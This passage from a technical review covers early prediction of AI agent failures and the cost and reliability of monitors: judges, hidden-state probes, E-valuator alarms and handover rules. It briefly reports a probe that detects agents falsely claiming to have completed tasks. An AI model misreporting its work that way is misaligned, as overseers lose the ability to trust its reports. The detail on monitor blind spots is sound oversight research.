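| Evidence used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Task and model's failure rate, no run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Within-task AUROC also rose among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise was not solely due to short runs dropping out of the later rows. On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed at chance from the second turn to the twentieth.

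The strength of the agent may explain the difference. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model (0.83), while predictions for the two strongest were no better than chance (0.44 and 0.49). A weak agent may fail visibly, for instance by repeating a command that keeps crashing, while a strong one may fail by making a single plausible but wrong edit. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only an association. If it holds, failures will become harder to predict early as agents improve.

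The hidden-state probes did no better, with within-task AUROC averaging 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The data for the second model rule out anything above about 0.55. The same hidden states predicted the run's length and software project almost perfectly. A baseline using only run length beat the probes on pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 but was at chance within tasks. This casts doubt on the claim in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that such probes can predict failure from the first round of a run.

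Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested other teams' monitors. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses decision trees to predict outcomes early, which makes benchmarking cheaper. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps.

A leak in the evaluation inflated another monitor's scores. Its designers tested it after 25% of each run, a point that can't be located until the run ends. A checkpoint at turn 10 therefore reveals that the run will last 40 turns, and long runs fail more often. The monitor's pooled AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of evidence.

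*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found the same pattern with seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study scored each SWE-bench Verified problem by how many of 16 other models failed it. This score alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the run reached about 0.62. Each model had attempted each problem only once, so comparisons within a problem were between different models. In those comparisons, knowing only which model was acting gave 0.72, and reading the run gave about 0.61. When the weaker of two models succeeded and the stronger failed, the predictors usually ranked the failed run higher, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise the models.

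### Judges that these studies left out

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test a reasoning verifier, a one-token verifier or a fully trained scalar critic. Shi and Assunção came slightly closer by fine-tuning a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but its scores added nothing measurable beyond problem difficulty and model identity. A reasoning verifier might detect that an agent has misread the issue, which word and error counts would miss. Or it might mostly learn which tasks are hard, as Hathidara's agent did when trained to forecast its own success.

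Two other studies suggest that the record of a run does contain information about its outcome. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) generated 50 runs per task and used a text encoder to turn every action and result into a list of numbers. For each task, they trained small classifiers on about 33 labelled runs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier's average AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the agent, with runs compared only to other runs of the same task.

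However, the classifiers read finished runs and had labelled examples from the same task. Gill and colleagues also trained a model that compares a new run with the average success and the average failure at its task. With four labelled successes and four labelled failures, it reached 0.84 to 0.89 on tasks it had not trained on. Developers have such examples while training an agent, because the agent attempts each task many times, but a user with a new request doesn't have them.

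Mohammadi's test with inserted faults also holds the task fixed. When told to check each step instead of reading only the final reply, the judge caught every fault that had left the reply unchanged and flagged none of 100 correct runs. These were deliberate faults in finished runs, so an agent's own mistakes halfway through a task are probably harder to spot.

### When stopping a run saves compute

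Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether early warnings are useful by replaying recorded runs, with the aim of solving as many tasks as possible within a fixed token budget. At each decision, a policy chose one of 250 coding tasks and drew one of its recorded runs at random, and the tokens used were deducted from the budget. One policy stopped runs that looked bad after five turns, so only the tokens used up to that point were deducted. Another let every run finish but chose tasks that a different model had often solved with few tokens.

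Depending on the budget, choosing tasks well led to 17 to 49 more solved tasks than stopping runs early did. Adding the monitor to the better policy reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, which could be due to chance.

The team then simulated monitors of known quality. To increase the number of tasks solved by stopping runs at turn five, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. If its mistakes were concentrated on harder tasks, it needed 0.90 or more. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. The real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 at turn five.

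The standard is high partly because the monitor has to improve on a policy that already avoids hard tasks. When the monitor stops runs on easy tasks, it saves some tokens on the bad runs but loses a solution each time it stops a good one. The replay also used recorded runs rather than live agents, and it relied on average costs from all those runs, which a developer would not know in advance.

### Interventions that backfire

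A system can interrupt the agent and then let it continue, instead of stopping the run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict failure and tested two interventions. One undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps pooled from several models across 21 unseen tasks, so the score may partly reflect task difficulty.

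The table shows success rates without the critic and with whichever version of the intervention worked best:

| Agent | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

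An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. If a share p of runs fail without it, and it rescues a share r of those and spoils a share d of the others, the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The expected gain is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures (r) and spoiled about 56% of successes (d), so it should help only if more than 82% of runs fail (p). About 89% did, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points. The best version gained 4.7 points in the trial and 2.8 on the full set of tasks. The 56% is very uncertain because the trial had so few successes.

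Rates from one set of tasks may not apply to another. Vasudev and colleagues report that interrupting GLM-4.7 recovered 25% of its failures and lost 15% of its successes over HotpotQA and GAIA together. By the formula, interrupting it should help whenever more than 37.5% of runs fail. On GAIA, 66% of runs failed, but every version of the intervention still lowered the model's success rate.

Nearly all the damage came from interrupting the agent in its first two steps, when it was about to give a correct answer. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen3-8B had the answer at once. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the critic interrupted the search, and after 18 steps the agent had given no answer. MiniMax-M2.1 failed to answer 3% of HotpotQA questions on its own and 46% with the critic.

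Better predictions would have helped only a little. Interrupting only the HotpotQA runs that were going to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 points, compared with 7 to 11 points for letting the agent finish twice and always picking the better answer. The critic's interventions were hardly better than random ones at the same rate. Qwen3-8B succeeded 51% of the time with the critic's interventions, 49% with random ones and 57% with none.

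### Why asking a human is different

A person who takes over a good run usually wastes some time but still finishes the task, so d is small. A person who takes over a failing run can often complete it, so r is large. Handovers to a stronger model in ALFWorld showed the same pattern, rescuing 113 runs and spoiling two. The AUROC needed to justify a handover can therefore be much lower than 0.84, depending on what a person's time costs.

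Take a task on which the agent succeeds 90% of the time, with the earlier costs of 100 for a failure and 20 for a handover. If the judge flags a share a of the failures and a share b of the successes, handing over the flagged runs saves on average

0.1 · a · (100 − 20) − 0.9 · b · 20 = 8a − 18b.

A judge that flags 10% of successes breaks even if it flags 22.5% of failures. For a yes-or-no judge, those rates correspond to a within-task AUROC of only 0.56. But if a handover costs 60, the saving is 4a − 54b, where a is the share of failures flagged and b is the share of successes flagged. A judge that flags 5% of successes must then flag 67.5% of failures to break even, which requires an AUROC of 0.81.

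Recognising hard tasks is also worth more when a person can take them over. Suppose an engineer could help with the two Django problems, at a cost of 20 per run:

| Policy | Average cost per run |
|---|---|
| Never hand over | 50 |
| Always hand over | 20 |
| Hand over every run at the harder problem | 15 |
| Hand over exactly the runs that would fail | 10 |

Knowing only which problem is harder is enough to get half of the possible saving over always asking the engineer. This doesn't require a judge to read the run, and the engineer could start before the agent has used any tokens.

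Shi and Assunção separate three reasons for failure that call for different responses. The system should stop or ask a person if the problem is too hard, switch to a stronger model if the current one is too weak, and try again if the attempt failed by chance. Chance failures are common. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same problem. A judge that mostly recognises hard problems is therefore better at choosing which runs to hand to a person than which to retry.

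The rule of handing over when q falls below 1 − h/L ignores the option of waiting a step before deciding. Suppose h is 20, L is 100, and a run has a 50% chance of success, which one more step will move to either 90% or 10%. Handing over now means a loss of 20. Waiting means an expected loss of 10 in the good case, because the agent continues, and 20 in the bad case, because it hands over, for an average of 15. Waiting is better unless the next step could do lasting damage, such as deleting data or making a payment. Li and colleagues similarly recommend letting the agent finish and then retrying if its final confidence is low.

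### Scoring every forecast in a run

A system that may hand over at any step needs good forecasts at every step. Raghu and colleagues propose a measure for this, the trajectory proper score:

TPS = Σ_t w_t S(F_t, Y),

where F_t is the forecast after step t and S is a score for a single forecast, such as 1 − (F_t − Y)². The weights w_t are positive and add up to 1. By default they favour early steps, and in a three-step run they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the forecasts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 and the run succeeds, the single scores are 0.84, 0.51 and 0.99, and the TPS is 0.755.

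As with the Brier reward, the expected score at each step is highest when the forecast F_t equals the true chance of success q_t. Every weight is positive, so the expected total is highest only when F_t equals q_t at every step. This holds even if the steps aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Many evaluations reduce a run's forecasts to one number before scoring it, which can reward dishonest forecasts. Scoring only the last forecast ignores the earlier ones. Scoring the average can favour exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 after the second. Honest forecasts average 0.65, but 0.8 has the best expected score, so forecasting 1.0 at the second step helps by raising the average to 0.75. Scoring the minimum penalises a judge for lowering its forecast over a problem that the agent later fixes.

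A judge can also score better on the TPS by knowing which tasks are hard, so the TPS cannot replace within-task AUROC. Another problem arises when a system acts on the judge's score. If a step limit ends a run, an evaluator can replace the missing outcome with an estimate of the chance of success at that point. Raghu and colleagues point out that this no longer works when a run stops because the judge expected it to fail, since the missing outcomes are then not a random sample. A developer could let a few randomly chosen flagged runs continue and give their outcomes extra weight.

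### Checking after every step

Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good run each time it checks. If it makes 20 independent checks, a good run gets through with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the judge flags 64% of good runs. Checks of the same run overlap a great deal, so the true figure will usually be lower, but it can still be far above 5%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in a related problem, using a standard test to detect changes in a stream of evaluation results. It found that repeating the test at the 5% level without correction raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

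The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the checks. At 0.25% each, 20 checks cannot flag more than 5% of good runs in total, but each check then needs much stronger evidence to flag a run. Ruan and colleagues instead choose how much of the 5% to allocate to each early round.

Calibration alone does not limit false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a judge scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and the rest at 0.5, and both scores match the true success rates. In 10,000 runs, about 50 low-scoring runs and 50 high-scoring runs would succeed. A rule that stops every run scored below 0.01 would stop about half of these successes. The rule may still be sensible, because 99.5% of the runs it stops would have failed. Limiting the share of successful runs that the system interrupts is a different aim from minimising expected loss.

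### E-valuator

E-valuator, the method by Sadhuka and colleagues, turns any judge's scores into an alarm with a limit on false alarms over the whole run. It asks how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

M_t = p_0(S_1, …, S_t) / p_1(S_1, …, S_t),

where p_0 is the probability density of the scores in failed runs and p_1 the density in successful runs. For example, M_t = 6 means that such a sequence of scores is six times as common among failures.

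These densities are unknown, so the method trains a classifier for each step, by default a logistic regression, to estimate the chance of success g_t from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule,

M_t = [(1 − g_t) / g_t] · [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the base rate of success. If g_t is 0.2 and 60% of runs succeed, M_t is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

If the ratio were exact, the threshold could be set at 1/α without further data, which is 20 for a 5% limit. Ville's inequality guarantees that in a successful run the ratio has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however many times one checks. An estimated ratio loses this guarantee, so E-valuator sets its threshold from labelled runs that it did not use to train the classifiers. It records the highest value that M_t reached in each successful run, then picks a threshold near the top of those values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled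 runs, the alarm will flag at most a share α of successful runs.

The number n of successful runs must satisfy

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 0.05, that is 59 runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues split the desired error limit between α and δ, which requires 116 successful runs for a limit of 5%. They also use half of the labelled runs to train the classifiers, so they would need nearly 800 labelled runs for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time.

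They tested the method with two kinds of judge. One was Claude Haiku 3.5, which they told to reply with nothing but a probability. The other was a pretrained process reward model, which scores each step of a solution in one pass:

| Judge | Task | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | MedQA (medical questions) | 0.700 | 0.021 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | HotpotQA | 0.654 | 0.137 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | GSM8K | 0.602 | 0.053 |
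| Process reward model | MATH | 0.692 | 0.184 |
| Process reward model | AIME | 0.624 | 0.083 |
| Process reward model | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.592 | 0.086 |

Neither kind of judge is clearly better. Each task had only one judge, so differences in the table could come from either the judges or the tasks. Neither judge wrote an analysis, so this comparison also lacks a reasoning verifier.

Using the ratio helped E-valuator catch more failures. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes. A threshold on the lowest raw score, with the same guarantee, caught 36% of failures. On MATH, stopping the flagged runs kept 86% of the agent's accuracy and used 84% of the tokens, a modest saving for the accuracy lost.

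An independent test by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, was less favourable to E-valuator. It compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw score, using a newer process reward model on MATH. Both caught similar shares of wrong solutions, but the single threshold raised its alarms about halfway through a solution and E-valuator considerably later. The version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality also exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models tested. The single threshold did much better than in the original experiments, possibly because the process reward model was stronger and left less for E-valuator's ratio to add.

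Even with a limit on the false-alarm rate, most alarms can still be wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs would succeed if left alone, and the alarm flags 5% of those and 40% of the other 100. It interrupts 45 good runs and 40 bad ones, so more than half of the handovers are unnecessary.

The limit also doesn't apply to each task separately. The predictor that knows only the success rates of the two Django problems could flag every run at the harder one. It would then flag nine out of ten failures and only one out of ten successes, which looks excellent overall. But that one success is the only successful run at the harder problem, so every success at that problem would be flagged.

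### Coarse or unstable verdicts

If a reasoning verifier answers only YES or NO, a threshold on its raw score can either stop a run at the first NO or never stop it. Suppose 10% of successful runs get a NO at some point. Stopping at the first NO would flag all of these runs, which exceeds a 5% limit on false alarms. The only rule that keeps the guarantee is then to never stop a run, so the judge catches no failed runs.

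The ratio can recover some of the lost detail because it uses the whole sequence of verdicts. Suppose a judge answers NO at 10% of the steps in good runs and 40% in bad ones, independently at each step. Every NO multiplies the ratio by 4 and every YES by 0.67. One NO is weak evidence, but three in a row bring the ratio to 64, above a threshold of 20. Real verdicts are less informative, because a judge that has misunderstood the task may repeat the same mistake at every step.

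Random variation in the judge's verdicts on the same run weakens the test but does not invalidate it, provided that the judge scored the labelled runs in exactly the same way. With many checks, most good runs will get a few bad scores by chance, so the threshold has to be lenient enough to let them through. Averaging several analyses at each step reduces this noise, but the developer must average the same number of analyses when setting the threshold. Asking the judge again after an alarm, or moving it to another hosting service, also changes the distribution of scores, so the developer must recalibrate.

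### When new runs differ from the labelled ones

E-valuator limits the share of successful runs that its alarm wrongly flags. This limit holds if future successful runs come from the same distribution as the successful runs used to set the threshold. A change in how often the agent succeeds does not affect the limit, as long as that distribution stays the same.

In practice, the successful runs usually change too. On harder tasks, even successful runs take longer and contain more errors, so their scores dip lower and the judge has more chances to flag them. For example, an alarm with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step flags about 5% of successful runs that last ten steps and 18% of those that last forty. A new agent, a new kind of task or an update to the judge can each change how often successful runs are flagged.

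Once a person takes over a flagged run, nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded, so the records don't show which alarms were false. To check that the limit still holds, a developer has to let some flagged runs continue, ideally in a copy of the environment where a failure does no harm.

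## What it costs to run a judge at every step

Every judge has to read the record of a run, and a reasoning verifier also writes an analysis. In a run of 50 steps, for example, each step might add 1,000 tokens to the record. The judge checks the run after every step, and a reasoning verifier writes 800 tokens per check.

### Reading and writing

When a language model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for every token. If the server stores those results, each check only has to process the 1,000 new tokens, and the judge reads 50,000 tokens over the whole run. If the server discards them, the judge starts again from the beginning at every check and reads

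1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens.

Reasoning adds 50 × 800 = 40,000 written tokens in both cases, provided that the judge drops each analysis before the next check.

Writing a token takes about as many operations as reading one. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, count 8d² + 4dm operations per token in each layer, plus 4d for each earlier token it attends to, where d is the size of the hidden state and m is the width of the layer's inner network. Without the attention term, reasoning raises compute by 80% when the server stores earlier results and by 3% when it doesn't. A one-pass critic that rereads everything uses about 14 times as much compute as a reasoning verifier of the same size that reuses stored results.

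The model can read thousands of tokens of a record in one pass because they are all known in advance, but it has to write its analysis one token per pass. For each pass, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With stored results, the judge in the example needs 50 passes to read the run and about 40,000 passes to write its analyses. At 50 tokens per second, the writing takes 16 seconds per check and 13 minutes per run. A server can write analyses for many runs at once, which lowers the cost of each token but doesn't shorten the wait for any one check.

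Developers who rent a judge usually pay by the token. If the service charges a tenth of its normal price for stored tokens and five times the normal price for tokens the judge writes, one-pass checks cost as much as 172,500 tokens at the normal price, because the developer still pays a little for the old part of the record at each check. Reasoning adds the equivalent of 200,000 more, which more than doubles the bill.

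Checking less often reduces both the tokens written and the tokens read. With a check after every fifth step, the reasoning verifier writes 8,000 tokens instead of 40,000, and a judge without storage reads 275,000 instead of 1,275,000. However, a visible failure can go unnoticed for up to four more steps. Another way to reduce reading is to give the judge only the last three steps, which comes to 147,000 tokens over 50 checks without any storage. Such a judge would miss a package that failed to install forty steps earlier.

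### Where a 76-fold difference comes from

Montgomery and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote up to 128 solutions to each problem. The scalar critic was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a value head, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reasoning verifier was Heimdall, an existing 32-billion-parameter model that writes a long analysis of each solution. These are the costs for 32 solutions to one problem:

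| | Scalar critic, 1.5B | Reasoning verifier, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to check each solution once | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Compared with writing the solutions | 2% | 155% |
| Time on one H100 chip | 1.66 s (one check each) | 3,424 s (two checks each) |

The reasoning verifier used 76 times as much compute as the critic, but it was also about 21 times as large. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so size explains a factor of about 21 and leaves a factor of about 3.6 for the reasoning. With one check per solution, the reasoning verifier would take about 1,030 times as long as the critic, or about 50 times as long after dividing by 21 to correct for size. This estimate is crude, since time doesn't scale exactly with size, but it is consistent with the point that writing out the reasoning increases time far more than it increases compute.

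The low-compute critic was not a good judge by itself. The solution it scored highest out of 32 was right 60.8% of the time, while the most common answer was right 66.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores raised the accuracy of voting to 68.8%, and a related method reached 69.1%.

Montgomery and colleagues gave both methods the same total budget for writing and checking solutions. The critic combined with voting was ahead by 6.1 percentage points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per problem and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. With two analyses per solution, its best setting, the reasoning verifier overtook the critic at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions. When the budget was measured in time, the critic stayed ahead up to 22.5 minutes per problem.

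The critic won at small compute budgets because it left nearly all the compute for writing more solutions. Once there are many solutions, another one adds little, and careful checking becomes a better use of compute. A system that decides on a handover has only one run to judge, so it can't take a vote or use the compute it saves to generate more candidates. The compute figures are still a useful guide for such a system, but the accuracy results are little help in choosing its judge.

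### What monitoring costs on coding agents

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the total overhead of running a judge on agents. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to read the last three steps of a coding run and answer CONTINUE, DELIVER or ABORT, with the probability of ABORT as the failure score. Their main monitor is in effect a one-token verifier, with scores averaged over five trained copies. It checks the run at step 5 and every third step after that, and the system stops the run once the score crosses a threshold.

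For comparison, large general models read the same steps, reasoned about them and stated a percentage. The bills below are for 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified by GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $28.44 without any monitoring. AUROC here compares moments at which runs had spent similar amounts:

| Judge | Monitoring bill | AUROC | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained 7B models | $0.44 | 0.622 | −4.5% |
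| GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.18 | 0.600 | +8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12.90 | 0.623 | +38.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 0.633 | +116.8% |

All four judges ranked failures about equally well, and the most expensive one cost more to run than the agent it monitored. The judges saw the same evidence but differed in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cost of reasoning. Liang and colleagues also priced the small models by GPU time and the large ones at list price, and they excluded training costs.

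They also derive a simple rule for when stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task:

g > m + r,

where g is the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, m is the monitoring bill as a share of that cost, and r is the share of successful runs that the system stops by mistake.

Claude Opus 5, judging runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747, compared with 0.561 for the small monitor. It saved 16.0% of the agent's cost but lost 4.3% of the successes, so the judge could cost at most 11.7% of the agent's cost without raising the cost per solved task. The judge actually cost 44.9%, and the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. On a set of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, the same judge lowered the cost per solved task by 26.5%.

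The small monitor cost little to run on Verified, but its saving was less impressive, since it stopped only 6 of the 119 failures. On the Pro tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. Cost per solved task can fall even when the agent solves far fewer tasks, which would be a bad result for anyone who needs the tasks done.

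### Probes that reuse the agent's own computation

A probe on the agent's hidden states doesn't even need to read the record, because the agent has already processed it. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) timed a probe that detects when an agent falsely reports completing a task. The probe scored a step in 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, while calls to GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge took about 1 to 3 seconds.

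These times aren't quite comparable, because the probe's time excludes capturing the hidden state and moving it off the GPU, and the judge's includes a full call to an outside service. But even if the excluded work took a hundred times as long as the scoring, the probe would add less than 20 milliseconds to a step.

The probe was also more accurate, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93 on three agents, compared with at most 0.84 for the judges. Unlike the judges, it was trained on labelled runs. It also targets only some task failures, since an agent that fails and says so counts as honest.

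Judges may not need to read the full record. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read the final answer and only the last 30% of the record, it needed about half as many tokens as with the full record, and its AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. This shortcut is better suited to checking the final report than to predicting the outcome halfway through a run.

Ruan and colleagues used probes to stop runs early. Their system checks the agent's hidden state after each of the first six rounds and stops the run if the failure score crosses that round's threshold. It chooses the six thresholds together to reach a set recall, here the share of would-be successes that survive every check. The table gives the share of generated tokens saved in a crafting game and a simulated store:

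| Environment | Agent | Saved at 90% recall | Saved at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

At 90% recall, the agent loses one success in ten. In the best case it uses 39.8% of the tokens, so tokens per success fall by 56%. In the worst case they fall by 16%. Ruan and colleagues measured savings only in tokens, not in time or money. They obtained the hidden states by running recorded text through the model again. Obtaining them in a live system would add some overhead, because the serving software they describe writes the hidden states to shared storage.

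These savings may come largely from giving up on hard tasks, since the hidden-state probes that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested on coding runs barely distinguished good from bad attempts at the same task.

Probes also have costs that don't appear in the time per check. Besides needing access to the agent's weights, a developer has to train a new probe for each agent. Ruan and colleagues even used a different layer for each of their three models. They give the number of runs after which a probe has paid for itself:

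N = C_data / (s·C − C_mon),

where C_data is the one-time cost of collecting runs and training, C is the average cost of a run, s is the share saved and C_mon is the cost of monitoring a run. If the data cost as much as 800 runs, the probe saves 45% and monitoring costs 5% of a run, it breaks even after 800/0.40 = 2,000 runs. A developer who wants statistical confidence that at least 99% of successes survive needs 299 more successful runs, or about 1,000 runs by an agent that succeeds 30% of the time.

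A new type of task can also require new data. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.50 on web research, no better than chance. The AUROC rose to 0.84 with four labelled examples for each combination of prompt and outcome.

A monitor without access to the model's weights can use external signals that take little compute to check. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that learns only from healthy runs and looks for unusual text, token probabilities and tool use. It takes under a millisecond per step, but it has to be calibrated for each agent. A version calibrated on a Qwen agent had an AUROC of 0.53 on a Llama agent, and recalibrating it on the Llama agent's own runs raised that to 0.89.

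A simple program can catch some failures without a model. In Dubey's tasks, a short program recomputed the agent's totals and checked that the agent had made every required tool call. The program caught 93% of the failures in 120 new runs and flagged none of the 64 correct ones. Such programs only work where a developer can specify in advance what a correct run must contain.

### Checking in two stages

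A system can run a cheap judge at every step and call a reasoning verifier only when the cheap score is doubtful. Say it continues when the score is above 0.9, hands over when it is below 0.3, and calls the verifier in between. If the cheap check costs c₁, the verifier costs c₂ and a share e of the checks are doubtful, the average cost of a check is

c₁ + e·c₂.

Running a cheap judge first and calling the verifier only for doubtful checks costs less than calling the verifier every time if the share of checks that the cheap judge settles, 1 − e, exceeds the ratio of the two costs per check, c₁/c₂. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the same condition for systems that try a cheap model before an expensive one, and warns that savings can disappear as the mix of requests changes. The small monitor by Liang and colleagues cost about $0.00024 per check,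 and the most expensive GPT judge cost 74 times as much. If 10% of checks are doubtful, using the two in stages costs 11% as much as calling the GPT judge every time. If harder tasks raise the doubtful share to 60%, it costs 61% as much.

The formula treats c₂ as fixed, but this is only roughly true, because a verifier that skips ten steps has to read all ten when the system next calls it. In the 50-step example, making five calls instead of 50 cuts the verifier's output from 40,000 tokens to 4,000, but the verifier may still have to read nearly all of the 50,000 tokens in the record.

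The savings also put a ceiling on how many failures the system can catch. Suppose that 20% of failing runs get a score below 0.3 at some point, another 40% get a doubtful score at worst, and the remaining 40% stay above 0.9 throughout. If the verifier recognises 80% of the failures it sees, the system catches

0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 52%

of them. A perfect verifier would raise this only to 60%, because the last group never reaches it. The two stages do help with false alarms. If 1% of good runs fall below 0.3 and 19% are doubtful, a verifier that wrongly rejects a tenth of the doubtful ones brings the total to 2.9%.

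In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement among quick checks as a sign of doubt. Their verifier, FlexiVe, looks for the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. It makes k quick checks with almost no reasoning and accepts the most common answer if a large enough share of them agree. Otherwise it makes k/8 slow checks with full reasoning, with a minimum of one. With 32 quick checks, its F1 score averaged 79.7 over four sets of problems, compared with 86.3 when it made 64 slow checks every time. On one of those sets, a version with eight quick checks scored higher than an ordinary reasoning verifier while generating about a third as many tokens.

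Agreement among the quick checks is a useful signal only if those checks are accurate, because when most of them make the same mistake, FlexiVe accepts the wrong result without running a slow check. Before training, quick checks used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than slow ones, but only 39% to 56% of the errors they reported were real.

There is little evidence from agents. Dubey simulated a system in which a low-compute monitor decides when to call a judge. Assuming the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good runs, the system kept 83% of the detections made by running the judge at every step, with 8% of the calls. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of good runs. With those rates, the system made 6% of the calls but kept only 43% of the detections.

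Letting the verifier overrule the cheap monitor is risky. In the same measurements, Gemini caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The cheap monitor caught every case of corrupted content, so a system that asked Gemini to confirm each alarm would have dismissed most of the correct alarms about it.

In *CURA* (2026), alarms on computer-use agents bring in a stronger model to help with the task rather than judge it. This rescued 23 failing runs, the same number as having the stronger model plan every task. Better planning had not rescued six of the 23, apparently because they needed help in the middle of the run. The same project found that a cheap judge looking at a single screenshot did no better than chance (0.497), so a cheap first stage is no use if it can't detect which runs are in trouble.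 *LEASH* (2026) checks for this problem by comparing its handovers to a stronger model with random handovers at the same rate, and it includes the monitoring calls in its cost per task.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several systems for other kinds of monitoring that use a probe followed by a language model and keep most of the language model's performance at little more than the probe's cost. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a scalar critic followed by a reasoning verifier on live agent runs.

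When Claude Opus 5 was the agent, the judge's bill was about four times too high. Calling the judge at a quarter of the checks would roughly break even, provided that it still stopped the same runs. But the small monitor that would choose those checks had an AUROC of only 0.561 on this agent, so its choices would be little better than random and would miss many of the useful calls.

### When wrong handovers cost more than compute

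Liang and colleagues stop runs to save compute. If the system hands them to an engineer instead, the sums change, because an hour of an engineer's time costs more than all 425 of their Verified runs. Suppose a handover costs $20 and, as before, the engineer always succeeds. At the thresholds used in the study, the judges would have saved the following amounts, after paying for the monitoring:

| Judge | Failures flagged (of 119) | Successes flagged (of 306) | Saved if a failure costs $50 | Saved if a failure costs $40 |
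|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained 7B models | 6 | 3 | $120 | $60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 28 | −$54 | −$224 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | $217 | −$73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 25 | $187 | −$53 |

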